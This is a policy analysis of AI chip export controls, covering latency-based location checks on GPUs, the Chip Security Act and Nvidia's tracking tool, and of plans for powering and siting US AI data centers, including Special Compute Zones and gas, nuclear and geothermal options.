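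A location check works by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, whose coast is almost 2,000 kilometers away. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 50% faster than in fiber, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometers.

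Winding cables and slow equipment add delay, which usually makes a chip look much farther away than it is. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is in China. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need to get an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

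Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of these location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart but good enough to identify the country in most places. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass.

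Location checks could cover every chip instead of a random sample, at little cost per chip, but they still depend on something like the registry proposed in 2023. If a smuggled chip stops responding, BIS will notice only if it knows that the chip exists and who should be reporting on it. BIS then has to send an inspector or punish the buyer. With an operating license, the chip would stop working unless its owner kept up the checks, an automatic penalty that the narrower proposal for location checks alone leaves out.

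### Back doors, lost sales and untested hardware

Nvidia's main objection is to remote control of chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any such feature. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read people's messages. The US government promoted it in the 1990s but abandoned it after researchers found flaws.

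Aarne, Fist and Withers had already written that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, because buyers would know about the operating license and users would prove specific facts without handing over their data. That addresses the concern about secrecy, but buyers have other reasons to worry. Whoever issues the licenses can shut down the chips, openly or not. Someone who stole the issuer's keys might do the same, and a long outage at the issuer could stop data centers that had broken no rules. A German or Indian company would also have to trust every future American government not to use the licenses in an unrelated dispute.

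These arguments are much weaker against location checks, which report on a chip without controlling it. Nvidia itself offers such a tool, which it describes as "read-only telemetry" that cannot disable a chip, according to Parameter. Location data could still reveal where a company keeps its chips and when it expands, but a regulator would need very little of it if it only wanted to know whether a chip is in China.

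Chinese officials distrust both ideas. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors. The episode suggests that Nvidia could lose sales in China over security features even when Washington permits those sales, which would make access to the Chinese market a poor reward for adding the features. But Beijing has also held back the H200 to help its own chipmakers, so Nvidia might lose many of those sales anyway.

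Sales elsewhere matter more to the argument, since most smuggled chips pass through other countries first. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new license rules were burdening honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's location software if that helped its customers get approval. This is one seller's view, but Aarne, Fist and Withers were counting on this response when they proposed market access as a reward.

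In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It also objects to the trade groups' demand for proof at global scale before any requirement, because that proof would require deploying the technology widely.

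There is good evidence that a chip can report its rough location, but much weaker evidence that it can do so reliably when a determined attacker has control of it. Physical attack remains the main weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, which showed that people with physical access to a modern server could defeat the protections behind remote attestation. *Secure, Governable Chips* had warned that existing products were not ready for such attackers. Location checks today may catch careless smugglers and make smuggling harder for others, but it would be unwise to sell China more powerful chips because of them.

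### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software in late 2026

Congress is now close to requiring some of these measures. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to do so and lets it choose the method. Location software would qualify, as would "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, which suit data centers that are not connected to the internet.

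Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound and matters for Fist and Grunewald's formula. If owners know the date of an audit, they can have the right chips in place that day, which makes the confidence level meaningless. However, the word "periodic" still allows the Commerce Department to choose random inspections.

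On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the act and two other chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put all three in the annual defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. The other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The measures had not become law as of December 4, but they probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

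Nvidia acted first. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips. The tool uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could prove the location of their chips in BIS audits. It also promised to keep checking chips at customers' sites and created a chief compliance officer post. Fist and Grunewald had asked chip companies for much the same measures in 2025.

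The requirement covers foreign cloud companies, the kind of front that Fist and Grunewald expected to smuggle chips in bulk, but Nvidia has not announced a start date, the chip models covered or the penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. It relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell and newer chips, which leaves out the H100s and H200s already abroad.

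Foster plans to introduce a stronger bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the operating license that Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed in 2024, along with the dispute over kill switches that the Chip Security Act was written to avoid.

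## Building data centers and their power supply in the United States

The Institute for Progress's Compute in America series, published between June 2024 and February 2025, is about expanding American compute instead of limiting China's. In the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), Brian Potter argues that power is becoming the main limit on construction. A large data center draws 100 megawatts or more. Potter quotes an energy consultant who put the building time at one to two years but the wait for power at "three years to none".

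Potter also considers a good reason to doubt that data centers will use much more electricity. Electricity use by American data centers doubled between 2000 and 2007, then stayed flat for ten years because operators cut waste, especially in cooling, even as worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. In 2007 a typical large data center spent 1.5 watts on cooling and other overhead for every watt that reached a computer. Potter argues that companies can't repeat this saving, because overhead at the best sites is already down to about a tenth of the electricity.

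### The forecast for 2030

In October 2024, Fist and Arnab Datta forecast the size of future clusters, groups of linked chips that can work on one task, in the second part of the series, a paper for the Institute for Progress. They started from the computation used in the largest training runs, which had grown about fivefold a year. A developer can meet some of that growth without a bigger cluster by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips worked at 33 percent of their peak speed instead of 20 percent.

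Both methods have limits. Perfect use of the chips, which is nearly impossible, would save a factor of 2.5. Longer runs could save another factor of 4.4 by extending training to about 14 months. Beyond that, a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Together, the two methods save at most a factor of 11. Fivefold annual growth would use up that saving in about 18 months, after which clusters would have to grow.

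Fist and Datta concluded that by 2030 the largest clusters would need about a million chips and 5 gigawatts, possibly spread over several sites. That is 5 kilowatts per chip, roughly three times what an H100 needs with its share of the server and cooling, so the forecast implies chips that use more power or well over a million of them. Microsoft and OpenAI were also reportedly planning a single 5-gigawatt supercomputer for as early as 2028.

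They estimated that power demand from AI data centers worldwide could grow by more than 130 gigawatts by 2030. They started from the 4.8 million AI chips made in 2023, assumed that production would rise 50 percent a year and that a quarter of the chips would be retired annually, and multiplied the total by the power each chip draws. American power generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts, much of it solar and wind. They inferred that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad.

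This comparison is weaker than the one for single clusters. The 130-gigawatt figure is the highest of five estimates in the paper, and the lowest, from Goldman Sachs, is 20 gigawatts. The 30-gigawatt figure comes from a 2021 government outlook, which predates the surge in demand that might lead utilities to build more. The comparison also sets worldwide demand against one country's supply.

### Why AI data centers want constant power

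Fist and Datta want firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock, because chips cost so much more than the electricity they use. In the third part of the series, published by the Institute for Progress in February 2025, they put the cost of building a data center at $45,000 per H100. Over a four-year life, that is $11,250 a year. An H100 draws 700 watts at its peak. They assumed 80 percent utilization, 25 percent overhead and a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

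700 W × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 per kWh ≈ $552 a year

Electricity therefore costs about 5 percent as much as the capital. A company would lose about as much from leaving its chips idle for 18 days a year as from paying double for power. The calculation leaves out the rest of the server. Including it would bring the cost of electricity to about $1,000 but would not change the conclusion, which also holds for newer sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. With the same assumptions, a year's electricity would cost about 7 percent as much as a year's capital.

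They also want much of this power behind the meter, generated at the site that uses it. A new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average, mostly because of permitting. Builders added about 4,000 miles of line in 2013, but a decade later they were adding only about 500 miles a year. More than 70 percent of the power projects waiting to connect to the grid eventually withdraw.

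Ben Della Rocca, who led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, doubted that on-site power would be enough. In *Energy*, a ChinaTalk interview with him, Fist and Datta, he said that few sites could generate three to five gigawatts themselves. A grid connection also gives a data center backup power and lets it sell power it doesn't need. Datta agreed that transmission mattered and said companies were leaving the grid because transmission lines had become so difficult to build.

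### Gas, nuclear and geothermal

Fist and Datta compared power sources mainly by how soon they could deliver.

| Source | Building time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | As little as three years | Turbine shortage; emissions |
| Large nuclear reactors | About 2030 at best for a 2024 start | Cost, regulation and lost experience |
| Small modular reactors | 11 years for Russia's first, 9 for China's | No American plant in operation |
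| Next-generation geothermal | Unproven at large scale | Finance for the first big plants |

They expected gas to supply most of the power at first. But they reported, based on a social media post and interviews with two industry experts, that GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had sold out beyond 2030. Gas plants also take up to 20 years to pay for themselves, while AI chips last about four. When a company replaces its chips, it may move to a site with cheaper power and leave the plant behind. Fist told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete in about ten years.

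New large reactors would come too late. The most recent American plant, Vogtle in Georgia, took more than 14 years and went $17 billion over budget. Factories could in principle build small modular reactors faster, but the first American project failed when the price of its power rose by half and the utilities that had agreed to buy the power refused to pay.

Datta was most enthusiastic about next-generation geothermal power. Drillers fracture hot rock underground, pump cold water down one well, and bring hot water up through two others to drive a turbine. Each set of three wells produces about 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster would need 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. American shale companies have drilled that many in a single year, and 61 percent of oil and gas workers have skills that transfer directly.

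The calculation shows that the country has enough rigs and crews, but not that the wells will perform as hoped. The working project that Fist and Datta cite, which the company Fervo built for Google, produces 3.5 megawatts, and five gigawatts is about 1,400 times that.

### Special Compute Zones

The February 2025 paper sets out the plan for Special Compute Zones in detail. A White House coordinator would choose the zones from federal land, retiring coal plants, nuclear sites and places with good geothermal resources. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version that Rebuilding.tech published under Fist's name alone, adds sunny areas for solar power.

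Much of the plan relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president authority over industry for national defense. The president could require manufacturers to fill data centers' orders for turbines and transformers first, and could lend money for new kinds of power plants.

The plan would also shorten reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, including leasing land. Fist and Datta would exempt steps that have little effect on the environment, such as design work and buying materials. They also suggest emergency procedures, exemptions from the Endangered Species Act, and classified reviews, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. They think the government might be able to waive NEPA for some projects and override state and local zoning.

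In return, companies would have to protect their AI models from theft. Fist and Datta think companies spend too little on this because they pay the full cost, while the public would suffer much of the harm from a theft. A company that takes the time to secure its data centers also risks falling behind rivals that don't. Faster access to power would make the effort worthwhile. The government would start from existing standards, such as the Defense Department's strictest cybersecurity certification for contractors, and add staff screening and simulated attacks. In their October 2024 paper, Fist and Datta had set the goal of withstanding routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

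Companies have their own reasons to guard models that cost them so much, so the market failure is only partial. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said that American labs depend on Chinese researchers and that strict background checks could drive them away. Fist accepted that thieves would probably get the models eventually, but he thought a delay would still be valuable because American companies could use their newest models for research in the meantime.

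President Biden's January 2025 order already combined federal sites with security requirements. Fist and Datta thought those requirements were too weak to stop state hackers. They also objected that the order made companies match their data centers with new clean power, which ruled out ordinary gas plants. And it opened federal land without a full plan for the turbine shortage or for the NEPA reviews that building there would trigger.

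Della Rocca, who had helped write the order, warned that aggressive use of national security powers could backfire. If an agency's legal case has weaknesses, opponents can sue, and a court may halt the project for longer than the review would have taken. Datta told ChinaTalk that he and Fist wanted only to streamline procedure, not to escape environmental rules. That fairly describes the exemptions for paperwork, but not waiving NEPA for whole projects.

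### Local consent and household bills

People who live near a data center breathe the exhaust from its gas plant and share its water and grid, while most of the profits go elsewhere. They often learn of a company's plans, and get a chance to object, through environmental review. Classified reviews and federal zoning powers would take away much of that chance, and residents would have to take the national security benefit on trust. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that there is little reason to give public land to private technology companies at all. It also wants Congress to limit White House efforts to override state and local authority.

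Fist and Datta answer that delay does harm too, and that projects exempt from NEPA must still obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. But federal land may not save as much time as they hoped. The law firm Perkins Coie warns in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) that building there could be too slow for data center companies, once agencies have weighed the interests of the environment, nearby communities and tribes. Overriding local objections could also strengthen the opposition that has already led states to consider moratoriums.

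A separate complaint is that data centers could raise household electricity bills. When a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, as Fist and Datta suggested for the near term, other customers must find power elsewhere. New on-site plants avoid that problem, but they still compete with utilities for gas and turbines, and the Defense Production Act would give the data centers priority. The AI Now Institute therefore wants data centers on federal land to take part in state utility planning, including studies of what they cost local customers.

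### Flexible use of the grid

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so the grid has spare capacity most of the time. A data center that used less power during peak hours, or switched to its own generators, could connect without waiting for a new power plant.

Fist and Datta's own figures support this alternative. An H100 that stops for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, wastes only about $112 of its capital cost, which most companies would accept if it let them open a year earlier. Short planned outages cost little, unlike long ones, so the need for power around the clock is less strict than Fist and Datta suggest.

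The Energy Department is funding research on flexible demand. Before a winter storm in early 2026, it also urged grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. But flexible demand can't replace the heavy power lines that a gigawatt site needs, and it helps less where the grid is short of power for weeks at a time.

### Building abroad

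Some countries can offer power and money sooner than the United States can. Fist and Datta themselves described a 5-gigawatt campus proposed in Brazil and large investment funds in the Gulf. If American companies own and run the data centers there, the United States keeps much of the profit and control, and foreign customers get faster service. Fist and Datta's argument for building in the United States is strongest for training the leading models, because American agencies can more easily protect and oversee a site at home.

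*America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 IFP paper, accepts a large role for data centers abroad. It recommends that American companies offer cloud services instead of only selling chips, since a cloud operator can check its customers and cut off access. It also calls for basic security measures wherever foreign countries get direct access to large amounts of compute, with location checks on chips in high-risk countries. This is consistent with the earlier series if companies train their best models in the United States and run many of the finished ones near customers.

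The exports paper also warns against building too much. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the capacity.

Most U.S. allies couldn't host the whole buildout. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

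### Power or chips

A shortage of chips, rather than of power, may be holding companies back. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a 2026 CNAS article, describes chip production as a binding constraint on that year's buildout. Fist and Datta had noted the chip shortage in 2024 but set it aside because it affects every country. That is reasonable for deciding where to build, but the shortage matters for their total of 130 gigawatts, which assumes that chip production grows by half every year.

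### The buildout by late 2026

The forecast for single clusters looks accurate so far. In February 2025, Fist and Datta described 5 gigawatts as about 50 times the size of the largest cluster. By November 2026, 5 gigawatts was about four times the size of the largest single site, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts that site's computing hardware at 1,037 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. The largest site would have to grow by about 60 percent a year to reach 5 gigawatts by October 2029, and several linked sites could reach that capacity sooner.

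The 2028 date in the reported Microsoft plan looks too early for a single site. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.7 gigawatts, including overhead, in the second quarter of 2028.

The prediction that most new capacity would go abroad has not come true so far. Most of the data centers Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though Epoch includes smaller ones in other countries. Companies managed this without Special Compute Zones, which suggests that Fist and Datta underestimated how much power the private sector could find.

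They seem to have been right about fuels in the near term. Companies are planning gigawatt sites in states like Texas because of plentiful gas and lighter regulation, according to Epoch AI. The Energy Department has lent money to restart two closed nuclear plants, and TerraPower broke ground on a new type of reactor in Wyoming in April 2026. The department aims to have ten new large reactors under construction by 2030, so they will supply little or no power before then. The projects the department highlights don't include geothermal power.

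The government has adopted much of the plan for federal land. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites and said it wanted data centers running by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). President Trump ordered faster permits that July, and in October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases to companies planning projects worth more than $500 million, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*.

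The Energy Department's site at Portsmouth, Ohio, has moved fastest. SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio plan 10 gigawatts of new generation there. It is the first computing project in a federal program that puts every permitting agency on the same timetable, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump’s attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, point out that developers with access to federal land still have to get through environmental review, find power, connect to the grid and raise money.

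The security duties that companies were supposed to accept in return are much less evident. Under the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies promise to supply or buy new power, pay for grid upgrades and invest in local jobs. None of the terms the Energy Department lists is about protecting AI models. Federal contracts usually include cybersecurity rules when the government is the data center's customer, according to Perkins Coie, but a company that only rents the land may not have such a contract. Individual leases could still add security terms, but companies that can get power on private land in Texas have little reason to accept strict ones.
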